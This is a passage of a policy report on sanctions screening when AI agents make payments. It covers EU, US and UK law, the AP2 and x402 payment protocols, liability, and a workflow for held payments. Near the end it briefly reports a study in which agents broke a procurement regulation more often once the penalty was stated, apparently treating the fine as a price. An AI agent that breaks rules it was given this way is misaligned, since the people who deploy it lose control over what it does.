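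The ban on repeat checks applies only to EU financial sanctions, so a bank may still check names against the American or British list, or act on suspicions of money laundering. The ten-second deadline still applies, so the bank will probably refuse a payment that triggers an alert from one of those lists. An international bank with a large US business may therefore keep rejecting some payments that the regulation was meant to let through.

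A separate part of the regulation requires a name check unrelated to sanctions. Since October 2025, a payer's bank in the euro area has had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer of a mismatch before she authorises the transfer. An agent that prepares transfers could receive both this warning and a sanctions refusal, which mean different things.

In the United States, OFAC's September 2022 guidance on instant payments lets each bank decide whether and how to screen them, based on its own risk assessment. OFAC generally considers purely domestic systems lower risk because it expects the US banks at both ends to have screened their own customers. The EU's reasoning is similar, but a US bank that skips screening on this basis is still strictly liable if a payment reaches a listed person. Its decision not to screen affects only the size of any penalty.

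OFAC also considers a payment riskier if it is unusual for the customer, such as one that is much larger than normal or goes to a foreign person the customer has never dealt with. An agent that searches the whole internet for the best price may regularly make such payments. Anna's deposit would have been her first payment to anyone in Georgia.

The EU removed the check to keep payments fast, whereas OFAC encourages the designers of payment systems to let banks take a suspicious payment out of the automated process so that they have time to investigate. OFAC calls this exception processing. FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, for example, lets a receiving bank accept a payment without yet crediting the customer while it looks into a concern. OFAC also wants systems to let the banks involved exchange messages about an alert. Without these messages, it warns, banks may process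 payments on too little information, or may block or reject large numbers of payments that have nothing to do with sanctions.

The EU's approach is better for innocent people with common names, because the bank that checks them has the facts to clear them. But it relies more on a single check. If the payee's bank misses a listed customer, no other bank will catch him on an instant transfer, and an error like Starling's incomplete list would be less likely to be noticed. A second check on the payment message would not catch every miss, but it would use different software, and often a different vendor's list, so it could catch a listed person whose own bank had misconfigured its screening.

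The American approach keeps that second chance at the price of more held payments, and leaves the number of them to each bank's caution.

### EU rules on automated decisions

EU sanctions law does not regulate who, or what, decides on an alert. Two other EU laws do so in part.

The new anti-money-laundering regulation (Regulation 2024/1624) applies from 10 July 2027. It makes checking whether customers are subject to financial sanctions part of the standard checks on every customer. Article 76(5) allows firms to make decisions by automated processes, including AI systems, on three conditions:

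1. The systems may use only data that the firm obtained through its customer checks under the regulation.
2. A decision to accept or refuse a customer, to keep a customer or carry out a one-off transaction, or to change how closely the firm examines someone, must be subject to "meaningful human intervention".
3. The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity to the authorities.

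Under the second condition, a bank cannot let software alone refuse an account application that raises a sanctions alert. The condition seems to apply to acceptance as well, so a bank that let a model clear the alert and open the account with no human involvement would also be at risk. The article does not define meaningful intervention. It could mean that a person approves each decision beforehand or that a person supervises the process and can step in, and the two readings would require very different amounts of staff time.

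Payments by existing customers appear to fall outside the second condition. Anna's wire is neither the start of a new relationship nor a one-off transaction by a non-customer, and holding it does not change her status as a customer. Beridze is not her bank's customer, so he would have no right to an explanation under this article. The new rule therefore gives the least coverage to the alerts that payment agents are most likely to cause.

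The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects anyone whose personal data a firm uses, including a payee. Under Article 22, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A firm may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

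Whether Article 22 covers a held payment depends on the consequences. A refused account or frozen savings would almost certainly be significant enough, but a $220 deposit that arrives a day late probably would not. The EU's data protection authorities have interpreted the human role strictly. Their guidelines on automated decisions require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the outcome, and do not accept a token review. A formal review can easily become a token one, as the radiologists who adopted a machine's wrong suggestions show.

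A firm cannot always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having another company run the software. In a 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing an automated credit score can itself be a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a company that sends automated sanctions alerts to shops, as TransUnion did, could be making decisions when the shops rely on those alerts. The court does not appear to have applied this reasoning to sanctions alerts.

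Article 22 of the GDPR does not restrict a model that clears alerts, because the person benefits from the decision. It protects innocent people from being refused by software, while sanctions law covers listed people whom software lets through. A bank could therefore use a model to clear payment alerts and send the rest to staff without much difficulty under the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 by clarifying when firms may rely on automated decisions for a contract.

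### Does the EU's AI Act treat screening as high-risk?

The EU AI Act probably does not class sanctions screening as high-risk, a category that carries heavy duties, including human oversight. Annex III lists the uses that qualify. For private financial services, it names systems that assess people's creditworthiness and those that set prices or assess risk for life and health insurance. It does not name sanctions screening, and it expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

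A bank's screening system could still fall under the high-risk rules if the bank also used it for another purpose, such as lowering a customer's credit score because of a past sanctions alert. The annex also covers some law enforcement uses, but only when public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use the system. A bank that screens to meet its own legal duties is unlikely to fall into either group.

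The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. The date makes little difference for ordinary name matching.

### United Kingdom

The UK has its own sanctions under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018. On 28 January 2026 the government closed OFSI's consolidated list of people subject to asset freezes, leaving the UK Sanctions List, which the Foreign Office publishes, as the only official list for firms to follow. The UK Sanctions List also includes people and ships subject to other measures, such as travel bans, so a reviewer who confirms a match must check which measures apply before freezing anything.

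UK sanctions extend to any company that a listed person controls or owns by more than 50%. The US rule applies at 50% ownership or more but does not cover control without ownership. If a listed person owns exactly half of a company but does not control it, the company is therefore blocked in the US but not in the UK.

Civil liability has been strict since 15 June 2022, so OFSI no longer has to show that a firm knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking sanctions. The Policing and Crime Act 2017 set the maximum civil penalty at £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater. A criminal conviction still requires knowledge or reasonable cause to suspect. Banks and many other firms must also tell OFSI as soon as practicable if they know or reasonably suspect that they are dealing with a listed person.

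UK sanctions regulations, like those in the United States, do not prescribe screening. The FCA requires the firms it supervises to have adequate controls against financial crime, and its guidance describes good screening practice. The UK has no equivalent of the EU's ban on checking names during instant payments, so British banks decide how far to screen domestic transfers.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also replaced the UK's version of GDPR Article 22. The new articles, in force since February 2026, generally allow firms to make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards. The firm must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as made by software alone if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The rules are stricter if the decision relies on especially sensitive data,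 such as religion or ethnic origin.

A British bank may therefore let software refuse a customer over a sanctions match and offer a human review afterwards. The review helps customers who learn of the refusal and its cause, but does little for people like the payees and charities in the earlier cases, who never found out why a payment had stopped.

### Must a person review every alert?

None of these rules requires a person to resolve alerts. The legal duties concern the payment, the customer relationship and the consequences for the person affected, and a firm may generally resolve an alert by any method that gives the right answer. Under US and UK law, a firm remains liable for wrongly clearing an alert, whether a person or a model cleared it.

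| Who | When they must screen | Against what | Is a human required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks and payment firms | No general federal duty. OFAC guidance leaves timing to each firm's risk assessment | OFAC's lists, companies that blocked persons own by 50% or more, and sanctioned countries | No. OFAC called human intervention "critical" in 2015 guidance |
| Banks and money transmitters that New York supervises | Binding: a continuing programme to stop forbidden payments | Parties and transactions that OFAC prohibits | No. The programme may be automated |
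| US stablecoin issuers | Binding duty to have a programme from 18 January 2027; detailed rule only proposed | US sanctions | Not settled until the Treasury's final rule |
| EU firms offering instant euro payments | Binding: all customers at least daily and after every list change; no repeat check during the payment | EU financial sanctions | Not under this regulation |
| EU firms making other transfers | EBA guidelines: at sign-up, after changes, and before a transfer completes | EU and national sanctions | Not for each alert |
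| EU firms under the anti-money-laundering regulation | Binding from 10 July 2027: as part of customer checks | Financial sanctions, including on owners of corporate customers | Yes, for automated decisions on accepting, refusing or keeping customers and on one-off transactions |
| UK firms | No set timing in sanctions law. The FCA expects adequate controls | UK Sanctions List, and companies that listed persons control or own by more than 50% | Not for each alert. A person can ask for human intervention after a significant automated decision |

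## Who screens an agent's payment: protocols, prototypes and liability

Anna, her bank and every other US party to a payment must avoid paying a listed person, but sanctions law does not specify which of them should check the payee. When she sends a wire, her bank checks. When her agent pays, who checks depends mostly on how the money travels. Card and bank payments still pass through regulated firms that screen their own customers. Stablecoins can move directly from one digital wallet to another, and then the only check may be whether the recipient's wallet address is on a list.

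Payment companies have written several protocols, or shared rules, for the messages between an agent, a seller and the firms that move the money. They designed these protocols mainly to show reliably that a user had authorised a purchase, and sanctions play little part in them.

### What a mandate proves

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Working groups at the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, are turning it into a standard, according to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

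AP2 has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate records what the user is buying and goes to the seller. A payment mandate records how much to pay, to whom, and with which card or account, and it goes to the firms that handle the money. Both carry digital signatures, so a firm can detect any later change.

Suppose Anna's agent books the guest house in Tbilisi while she is watching. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, the booking would go roughly like this:

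1. The guest house sends the agent a signed checkout with the room and the price.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary code with no language model behind it, shows Anna the checkout, and she signs both mandates.
3. The agent sends the payment mandate to Anna's wallet provider, which verifies it and releases a payment credential, such as a one-time card number.
4. The guest house confirms that Anna signed the same checkout it issued, and its payment provider takes the money.
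5. The agent receives a receipt for each mandate.

If Anna will be away, she signs an "open" mandate that sets limits. The agent later signs the final version with its own key, and the firms check that this version falls within those limits. In the protocol's sample, a user allows up to $200 at one named shop for one hour, and the agent spends $199.

Firms must run these checks in ordinary code because the designers treat the agent as a potential attacker. A valid mandate is therefore good evidence that Anna approved the payment, or at least approved limits that allow it. But it doesn't establish who Beridze is, so a listed person who ran a guest house could be paid under a valid mandate. Neither the specification nor AP2's *Payment Mandate*, which defines the data fields, mentions sanctions.

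Those fields contain little that a screener can use. The mandate must include an ID and a name for the seller, and may include a website. It has no field for the seller's owner, address or country, or for the payer's name. If a separate firm starts a bank payment for the user, the mandate must give that firm's legal name, but only a "human-readable" name for the seller. Anna's mandate could name the payee as "Old Town Guest House" without mentioning Giorgi Beridze. Software that screened it would raise no alert about him, whether or not he was the listed man.

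The payment mandate also leaves out what Anna bought. It holds only a coded fingerprint of the checkout, which proves that the payment and checkout belong together but can't be turned back into a description. The designers write that an automated way to fetch the checkout mandate would be very useful, but left it out of the current version. An agent must also reveal only the parts of an open mandate that a firm needs for its check. This protects Anna's privacy, but nobody has yet defined what a sanctions reviewer needs.

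AP2 allows new kinds of limit, so a mandate could in principle require confirmation that the seller's payment provider had screened the owner. None of the eight limits the protocol defines does this. They cover matters such as the amount, budget, date and permitted sellers.

### Card payments: the same firms screen, with one more way to fail

An agent's card payment still goes to the card issuer for approval. An earlier version of AP2 used the payment mandate to notify issuers and networks that an agent was involved "without altering network flows", as PayPal put it. The issuer therefore screens Anna as before, and the guest house's payment provider screens Beridze.

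Other card payment schemes also focus on permission and identity. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published in 2025, passes the seller's payment provider a token that works only for one seller, up to a set amount and until a set time. Mastercard's Agent Pay issues card tokens for registered agents to use. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds a signed statement of the agent's identity to the agent's web requests, according to *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a page by the stablecoin company Eco.

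The protocols could still affect what happens after an alert. AP2's payment receipt has only two statuses, success and error, so a payment provider that held Anna's deposit while it checked Beridze would have no status to report for the hold. If it sent no receipt, the agent would have to wait, because AP2 doesn't let an agent present another open mandate until the last one has been rejected. If it sent an error, the agent could try a different guest house, and Beridze would lose the booking before anyone had looked at his file. A provider could invent an error code for a sanctions review, but the agent would have to know what the code meant.

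The specification recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. A one-hour mandate, like the one in the sample, would expire during most reviews, since fewer than half of the firms the FCA assessed resolve the average alert within one working day.

Under AP2, any firm in the chain can challenge the payment, for example by asking Anna to confirm it in her banking app, and a seller that is unsure what she wants can require her to come back and confirm. These challenges establish Anna's identity and that she wants the room. Questions about Beridze have to go to him, and only his own payment provider can contact him directly.

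### Stablecoin payments: an address instead of a name

x402 is an open standard, developed by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, for paying with stablecoins over the web. The name comes from 402, the web's long-unused status code for "payment required". A seller's server gives the agent a price, and the agent signs an authorisation to transfer the coins. A firm called a facilitator then submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.

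On Base, Coinbase's blockchain, the authorisation contains the payer's and recipient's wallet addresses, the amount, the times between which it is valid, and a number that prevents anyone from using it twice, but no names. Privy supplies wallets to app developers, and its guide *Sanctions screening for x402 payments* explains how an app can check the recipient before any money moves. The developer loads the wallet addresses on OFAC's list into Privy's system, which compares the recipient's address with the list each time an agent asks to pay. If the address is there, the wallet does not sign the authorisation.

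| Payment | What travels with it about the parties | Who could compare Beridze's own name with a list |
|---|---|---|
| Bank wire | Names and account numbers, usually some address details | Anna's bank, the banks along the route and Beridze's bank |
| Card payment with an AP2 mandate | The seller's ID and trading name, perhaps a website | The guest house's payment provider, from its own customer file |
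| x402 stablecoin payment | Two wallet addresses | Perhaps nobody, unless Beridze keeps his wallet with a firm that identifies its customers |

Screening by wallet address would be better for Giorgi Beridze than screening by name. Two men do not share an address by accident, so he would not be flagged for resembling the listed man. An address check produces few false matches because it looks only for listed addresses, so it also misses a listed person unless a government has connected the address to him. Only a small share of list entries include an address. Privy warns that an address check covers only direct payments to known addresses, and recommends adding a service that scores the risk of other wallets.

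The check also depends on the developer. Privy describes itself as "infrastructure, not a compliance program" and leaves each app to work out its legal duties. If the developer forgets to connect a wallet to the rule, that wallet has no protection. A faulty rule also looks like a working one until someone tests it with a listed address. Starling's screening failed in a similar way, and the bank took more than five years to notice.

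Coinbase's *Verify payment*, part of its developer documentation, describes comparable wallet rules. They accept or reject a payment based on its amount, the recipient's address or the network, and the system rejects any payment that no rule accepts. Coinbase also lets users give a developer's server permission to sign payments while they are away. The permission expires at a set time, and either side can cancel it sooner.

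Rules that can only accept or reject a payment suit exact address matches, which leave little to investigate. But risk scores estimate how closely a wallet is connected to suspicious ones, and like name matches, they can be wrong about an innocent person. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, therefore has a screening tool that can recommend a middle option, reviewing the wallet by hand, as well as denying the payment or freezing the wallet. BlockSec's *x402 · pay-per-request compliance API* advertises address labels and risk scores that an agent can buy one request at a time, with "no human in the loop".

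A person whose payment fails may not learn why. Privy advises developers to return a vague refusal, because detailed reasons would let somebody work out the list by trial and error. That makes sense for a private risk score, but less so for OFAC's addresses, which OFAC publishes. An innocent payee cannot correct a mistake without being told about it, a problem that people with a TransUnion alert faced.

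A stablecoin's issuer can also freeze coins after they reach a listed person, though by then the payer has already broken the law. Tether, which issues USDT, and US law enforcement froze about $344 million in tokens linked to Iran's central bank. OFAC then added two of the bank's wallet addresses to the SDN List.

### A prototype that can answer "pending"

See and Tan (2026) built a system that puts the legal checks into the payment itself, and describe it in *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails*. See works at the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, and Tan works at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. They present the work as their own, not as the policy of either body.

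The prototype uses a buyer agent, a seller agent and a compliance agent between them. The buyer agent signs a payment authorisation like those in x402, but the compliance agent sends it to a program on the blockchain instead of straight to the seller. The program applies a sanctions policy and a source-of-funds policy, which checks where the buyer's money came from, then returns PASS, FAIL or PENDING and records the result on the blockchain. The language models can negotiate but cannot override the program.

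See and Tan demonstrate two payments. In the first, both checks return PASS and the money moves at once. In the second, the amount exceeds a limit that triggers the source-of-funds check, so the program returns PENDING and no money moves. The compliance agent then proposes splitting the payment in two. The seller receives the first part, which meets the existing conditions, and the rest goes into escrow, an account that neither side can draw on. Once the buyer submits evidence of where the money came from, the compliance agent releases the rest.

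Splitting the payment is reasonable in that case because the problem was its size. A smaller sum stays under the limit and needs no further evidence, and the buyer can supply the missing document for the rest.

Splitting the payment would be wrong for a possible sanctions match, because the doubt is about the payee and applies equally to every dollar. Suppose the compliance agent sent Beridze $110 at once and put the other $110 in escrow. If he turned out to be the listed man, Anna would have paid a listed person $110, and under strict liability the smaller sum would be no defence. The escrowed half might also be property in which a listed person has an interest, so whoever controlled the escrow might have to block and report it instead of returning it to Anna. If Beridze turned out not to be the listed man, he would have received half his money a little sooner, but nobody could have ruled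 out a violation when it was sent.

The evidence also has to come from someone other than the buyer, who can explain her own savings but cannot prove a stranger's date of birth. The prototype's compliance agent deals with the seller's agent too, so it could perhaps ask for Beridze's documents, but See and Tan do not demonstrate this.

The demonstration includes no sanctions match and no payment that returns FAIL. The paper also does not report how the sanctions policy identifies a listed person or how often it is wrong. The useful part for screening is the third answer, PENDING, which AP2's receipts and simple wallet rules lack. A system that used PENDING for sanctions alerts would need a separate rule to hold the whole payment. Its records would also need care, because blockchain entries are very hard to erase and a false match could leave a lasting mark against an innocent payee.

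### Who is liable when an agent pays a listed person

The fullest legal analysis so far is *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* (Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026), by five lawyers at the US firm Cahill Gordon & Reindel, two of them former federal prosecutors. Its example is a hypothetical US company whose AI agent makes a routine stablecoin payment to a wallet belonging to Iran's central bank.

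The lawyers consider whether an AI system can legally be an "agent". Under traditional agency law, an agent agrees to act for someone and understands duties such as loyalty, which software may be unable to do. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts, fits better because it defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. The lawyers think this debate will matter little to enforcement. They expect authorities to focus on the people and firms around the software, and to ask who controlled the payment, who knew or could have known about the recipient, and who benefited.

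- **Control** covers who put money in the wallet, who set the agent's permissions, who controlled the signing of payments and who could have stopped this one.
- **Knowledge** covers who had, or could have had, customer identities, screening results, data on risky wallets or other warning signs.
- **Benefit** covers who gained from the payment or from running the agent.

Because civil liability is strict, OFAC could pursue several parties, so these questions are better treated as a way to predict which ones it would pursue and how hard. No enforcement case has tested such predictions yet.

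The table applies the questions to Anna's deposit, assuming that her agent paid it in stablecoins and that Beridze was the listed man.

| Party | Control | Knowledge | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (user) | Funded the wallet, set the limit, could cancel the agent's permission | A trading name or a wallet address, if the agent showed her either | The room |
| Agent provider (deployer) | Decided how the agent picks sellers and whether it screens them | Which seller the agent chose; could have bought data on the wallet | Perhaps a fee |
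| Wallet provider | May have signed the payment and could have refused to | Both wallet addresses; perhaps Anna's identity | Perhaps a fee |
| Stablecoin issuer | Can freeze the coins, usually after they arrive | Wallet addresses; identities of its direct customers only | Income from the reserves behind the coin |

Enzer and colleagues consider the deployer the most likely party to be held liable if it funds the wallet, sets the agent's goals and spending limits, or benefits from the payment. A wallet provider risks liability if it holds the coins, signs the payments, or fails to run a check that would have stopped one. An issuer risks liability if it can freeze coins, and pending stablecoin rules could add to its duties. A developer who kept no control over the payment software faces the least risk.

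Their order works well for a company that runs its own agent, because that company does everything on the deployer's list. With a consumer product, the provider and the consumer each do some of those things. The provider built the agent, but Anna funded the wallet, set the limit and got the room. By the lawyers' list, she looks more like a deployer than the provider does, although she knew the least. Their article does not treat the consumer as a separate category.

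If Anna told the agent to find a room for under $250 and never saw a name, she may still have breached sanctions as a US person. The starting point for a penalty on so small a payment would be $1,000, but under its guidelines OFAC also considers what a person knew and how experienced they are in business, and it can close a case with a warning letter or do nothing. A fine for a holiday booking seems very unlikely, and criminal liability is even less likely. The lawyers warn that prosecutors can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but US law requires that the person believed a fact was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Anna did neither, but a company that knew its agent often dealt with high-risk places and chose not to screen, to avoid finding out, might have done both.

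Showing Anna the payee's name would probably not have prevented the breach. She doesn't have his date of birth to compare with a sanctions list, and she has no reason to think Giorgi Beridze is anyone but a man with a guest house. It might even make her position worse, because the approval screen would be evidence that she had seen his name. The provider and the wallet firm could have screened the payment at little cost, so it makes sense for the duty to fall mainly on them.

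Contracts may shift the risk the other way. Enzer and colleagues advise platforms to define "user" to include any software acting for a person, to have agents log their acceptance of the terms, and to add clauses requiring other parties to cover the platform's losses. These clauses cannot stop OFAC from penalising the platform, but they can determine who ultimately pays. Companies ordinarily bargain over such terms with each other. A consumer, however, could be bound by terms that only her agent had read, although consumer law may limit how far a company can enforce them.

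The same lawyers recommend screening at several points before a payment settles, and programming agents to pause when something looks wrong, ask about it, record their reasoning and send some cases to a person. They warn that authorities may treat the lack of such a procedure as a sign of weak controls. A wallet that can only accept or reject payments would fall short of that advice when a match is uncertain.

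If Anna's agent had paid by card, the guest house's payment provider would have been the obvious firm to pursue. It held Beridze's identity documents, had a duty to screen him and could have refused to pay him. The lawyers leave such firms out because their article is about digital assets. Liability for the stablecoin payment is harder to assign because the payment can reach him without passing through any firm that knows who he is.

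### How regulators and banks are responding

The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* in late November 2026. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the regulator is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions. A business that calls itself a technology provider is not exempt from authorisation, which it may need for payment services. A company whose agent moves people's money in the UK may therefore have to become a regulated firm and take on the financial crime duties that come with that status.

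Banks and other regulated firms remain responsible for the AI systems they use, including those they buy. The FCA also wants them to prepare for customers who act through agents. A firm should work out how it will recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help when something goes wrong. It should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders or that come from a wallet an agent controls, and what liability that would bring.

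These expectations fit AP2's mandates well, since both are about the customer's permission. The request for a way to get help matters more for sanctions, because when a payment is stopped over a name, the customer has nobody to ask unless the firm has planned for it. A few days later, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported that the FCA had called for clear limits on agents and given firms examples of good and poor practice.

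Firm rules are some way off. In October the FCA said it planned a framework covering agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability and payment execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The FCA also intends to hold a "policy sprint" with firms and technology companies.

The industry calls the identity part of this work "know your agent", after "know your customer", the checks a bank makes on a person who opens an account. The bank would want to know which company runs the agent, which person it acts for and what that person has allowed. Visa's protocol supplies some of this by signing the agent's identity. AP2 proves the permission but does not certify who the agent is, according to Eco, which regards the two as complementary. Ant's work with Mastercard and Visa on recognising trusted agents has a similar purpose.

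For sanctions screening, an agent's identity would mainly be useful as a point of contact. A bank that knew which company ran Anna's agent could send her a question through the agent. Today a bank that holds a payment may not know that an agent made it. However, a trusted agent can still pay a listed person, so it would be a mistake for a bank to relax its checks on payees because it recognised the agent.

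Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* that major US banks were restricting AI agents' access to customer accounts by October 2026. The reasons include the risk of unauthorised payments and the question of who would be liable for them, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (2026). Callsign, which sells fraud controls to banks and so has an interest in raising alarm, claims in *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it* that many banks already block agents in their online banking, and that banks bear the whole loss when a scammer deceives a customer who pays through an agent.

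British banks have also been developing their own agents. A year ago, NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were working with the FCA to prepare trials with retail customers, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Running its own agent would help a bank with screening, because the bank would know who the customer was and that an agent had made the payment, and could ask the customer about a held payment in its own app.

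Blocking outside agents protects a bank from payments made with stolen or misused logins, but it may weaken the screening of payees. Anna can still give her agent a card or move money into a wallet that the agent controls. With a wallet, her bank would see a transfer to the wallet company and screen that company's name. The bank would not see the later payment to Beridze, and whether anyone compared his name with a list would depend on the wallet company.

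## What a payment agent should do with an uncertain match

If Anna's agent pays the $220 deposit by bank transfer, two people may have to approve the payment. Anna taps a button on her phone to confirm that she wants the room. If the name Giorgi Beridze raises an alert, a reviewer at her bank also has to decide whether he is the man on the sanctions list. A company could describe either step as "human approval", but only the reviewer's decision deals with sanctions.

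### Confirming a payment and clearing a match

| | Anna's confirmation | The reviewer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does she want this payment? | Is the payee the listed person? |
| Evidence | Her own plans, the price, the seller's trading name | The list entry, the payee's date of birth and documents |
| Mistakes it can catch | A wrong room, a wrong amount, a stolen login | A payment to a listed person, or a needless hold on an innocent one |

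Anna's confirmation cannot replace the review, however careful she is. She wants the room, so she would approve the payment whether this Beridze is the listed man or someone else, and the bank cannot use her answer to tell which he is. Someone knowingly paying a listed associate would also confirm. Her consent also doesn't protect the bank, which is strictly liable whatever its customer wanted.

Showing Anna a prompt such as "This payee may be on a sanctions list. Continue?" would be worse than showing her no prompt. She would have to decide without training or Beridze's date of birth, and the prompt would cast suspicion on him in front of his own customer. She can still help by giving the reviewer evidence, such as the booking page or his emails.

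The reviewer's decision cannot replace Anna's either. If the review takes three days, the price may have changed or she may have booked elsewhere, so the agent has to ask her again before it pays.

The agent should not clear the match itself, because it works for the person who wants the payment to go through. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, proposes that whoever deploys an agent should prove their identity and that the company running the platform should monitor payments. The survey treats the agent as an automated process with no regulatory status of its own.

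### A cost rule for sending an alert to a person

A bank can decide which alerts need a reviewer by comparing two costs. It should clear an alert without review only if

*p* × *C* < *R* + *D*

where *p* is the probability that the alert is a true match, *C* is the cost of letting a listed person through, *R* is the cost of a review and *D* is the cost of the delay.

Suppose, for illustration, that a missed match costs £50,000 on average, counting the investigation, lawyers, any penalty and the harm the sanctions were meant to prevent. A review costs £8 (12 minutes of an employee's time at £40 an hour), and the delay costs another £4. Review then costs less than releasing the payment if the probability of a true match is above 12 ÷ 50,000, or 0.024%, about 1 in 4,200.

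In the invented bank's payment screening, only about 1 alert in 1,000 was real. Each alert should still go to a person, because clearing it unread has an expected cost of £50, while reviewing it costs £12.

The rule assumes that reviewers catch every true match. If they miss a share *m*, a review prevents only (1 − *m*) × *p* × *C*, and the limit rises. If *m* is 25%, the limit is 0.032%, so the 1-in-1,000 alert still goes to a person.

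The probability should reflect everything the bank knows when it decides. Anna's transfer includes little more than a name, so a model has almost no information that could lower the probability. With a full date of birth, the most accurate model in the alert-clearing experiment would wrongly clear about one listed person in every 64,000 alerts it cleared. The expected cost of accepting such a clearance is 78p, far below £12. At these costs, it therefore makes sense for people to review name-only payment alerts and for a model to clear many customer alerts.

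### Where the rule breaks down

The law sets no price on a breach, so the bank has to choose *C*, and the choice decides the result.

| Assumed cost of a missed match | Limit | What happens to a 1-in-1,000 alert |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 1.2% | The bank clears it unread |
| £50,000 | 0.024% | A person reviews it |
| £1,000,000 | 0.0012% | A person reviews it |

The lowest figure is not absurd, since OFAC's starting penalty for an ordinary breach as small as Anna's is $1,000. Even at £50,000, if 1 alert in 1,000 is real, the rule would accept a model that wrongly cleared up to 24% of listed people. A bank that wrote this down and acted on it would give investigators evidence of recklessness, which can raise the penalty, so the cost of a miss depends partly on why the bank missed it.

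*Sanctions Screening*, guidance from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, rules out part of this reasoning. It lets banks use a risk assessment to add controls, but not to justify leaving a customer or payment unscreened. A bank elsewhere could adopt a similar safeguard by setting a minimum detection rate first and using the cost rule only to decide where reviewers spend their time.

The £4 figure for delay is also doubtful. If the hold costs Beridze the whole booking, worth perhaps £165, the limit rises to about 0.35%, and the rule would clear a 1-in-1,000 alert without review. The bank does not bear that loss, so it will probably leave it out of its calculation, and under strict liability it gets no credit for sparing him. A faster review would help him without letting more listed people through.

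The probabilities are hard to measure because true matches are so rare. If a bank's reviewers recheck *N* cleared alerts and find no listed person, the bank can be 95% confident only that the rate of true matches among them is below about 3 ÷ *N*. To show that the rate is below 0.024%, they would have to recheck 12,500 alerts without finding a listed person, which would take 2,500 hours at 12 minutes each. The bank would also have to trust its reviewers to recognise a listed person.

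Finally, the rule assumes a reviewer is free to take each alert. When a queue forms, each extra alert delays all those behind it, so *D* grows with the number of alerts. A team that cannot keep up should review the alerts with the highest *p* × *C* first, rather than in order of arrival.

The bank should build the rule into its screening software and leave penalties out of the agent's instructions. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested agents that chose suppliers for a company under an environmental regulation. When the instructions said only that the law required certified vendors, most models always complied. When the instructions also stated the penalty, compliance fell substantially in every model. The models may have treated the penalty as a price they could choose to pay.

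### One held payment from start to finish

Suppose Anna's agent has ordered the transfer and her bank's software raises an alert about Beridze. The steps below build on Enzer and colleagues' advice that agents should pause and escalate, and on OFAC's guidance for assessing a match.

1. **Stop.** The bank holds the full $220, and the agent starts no other payment to Beridze. The agent records the payment as "held", because "failed" would invite another attempt.
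2. **Keep the original data.** The agent saves the payee's name exactly as the guest house supplied it, in Georgian script if it came that way, with the invoice and the account details. If software has tidied the name, a reviewer cannot tell whether an odd letter came from the payee or the program. CBUAE asks banks to watch for points where someone could change or remove information before screening.
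3. **Ask only for what would settle the identity.** The list entry has a date of birth, so the bank asks for Beridze's. If it is decades away from the listed one, the bank needs nothing more. If it matches, the bank asks for his passport number. He answers through his own bank or a secure page, so that neither Anna nor her agent receives his documents.
4. **Pass the case to the responsible firm.** For this transfer, that is Anna's bank. For a card payment it would usually be the guest house's payment provider, and for a stablecoin payment the wallet provider, if there is one. The agent hands over the booking records and receives a case number.
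5. **Record the decision.** The bank keeps the evidence and the reasons, and the agent keeps the case number and a log of its own actions.
6. **Tell Anna what the law allows.** She learns that the bank is holding the payment, that no money has reached the guest house, and when she will hear more.
7. **Set a time limit.** The bank might promise an update within one working day and a senior decision within five. Reaching the limit must never release the money automatically.
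8. **Release, return or freeze the money.** The bank decides, and the agent carries out Anna's side of the result.

The record in *Provable Compliance* (2026), a proposed standard for compliance evidence, includes the version of the list, when the firm retrieved it, the ownership analysis, the match confidence and the basis for the decision. The version and time matter because a payee whom the bank correctly clears on Monday may be added to the list on Tuesday. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes writing an agent's rules in a form software can read. Its example for a bank's payment agent logs the payee's screening score and an escalation number, which would link the agent's log to the reviewer's file.

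The last step depends on what the bank concludes.

| Conclusion | The money | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Beridze is not the listed man | The bank releases it | Checks with Anna if her approval has expired, then completes the booking |
| Sanctions forbid the payment, but no blocked person has an interest in it | The bank rejects the payment and returns the money | Tells Anna and does not resend it |
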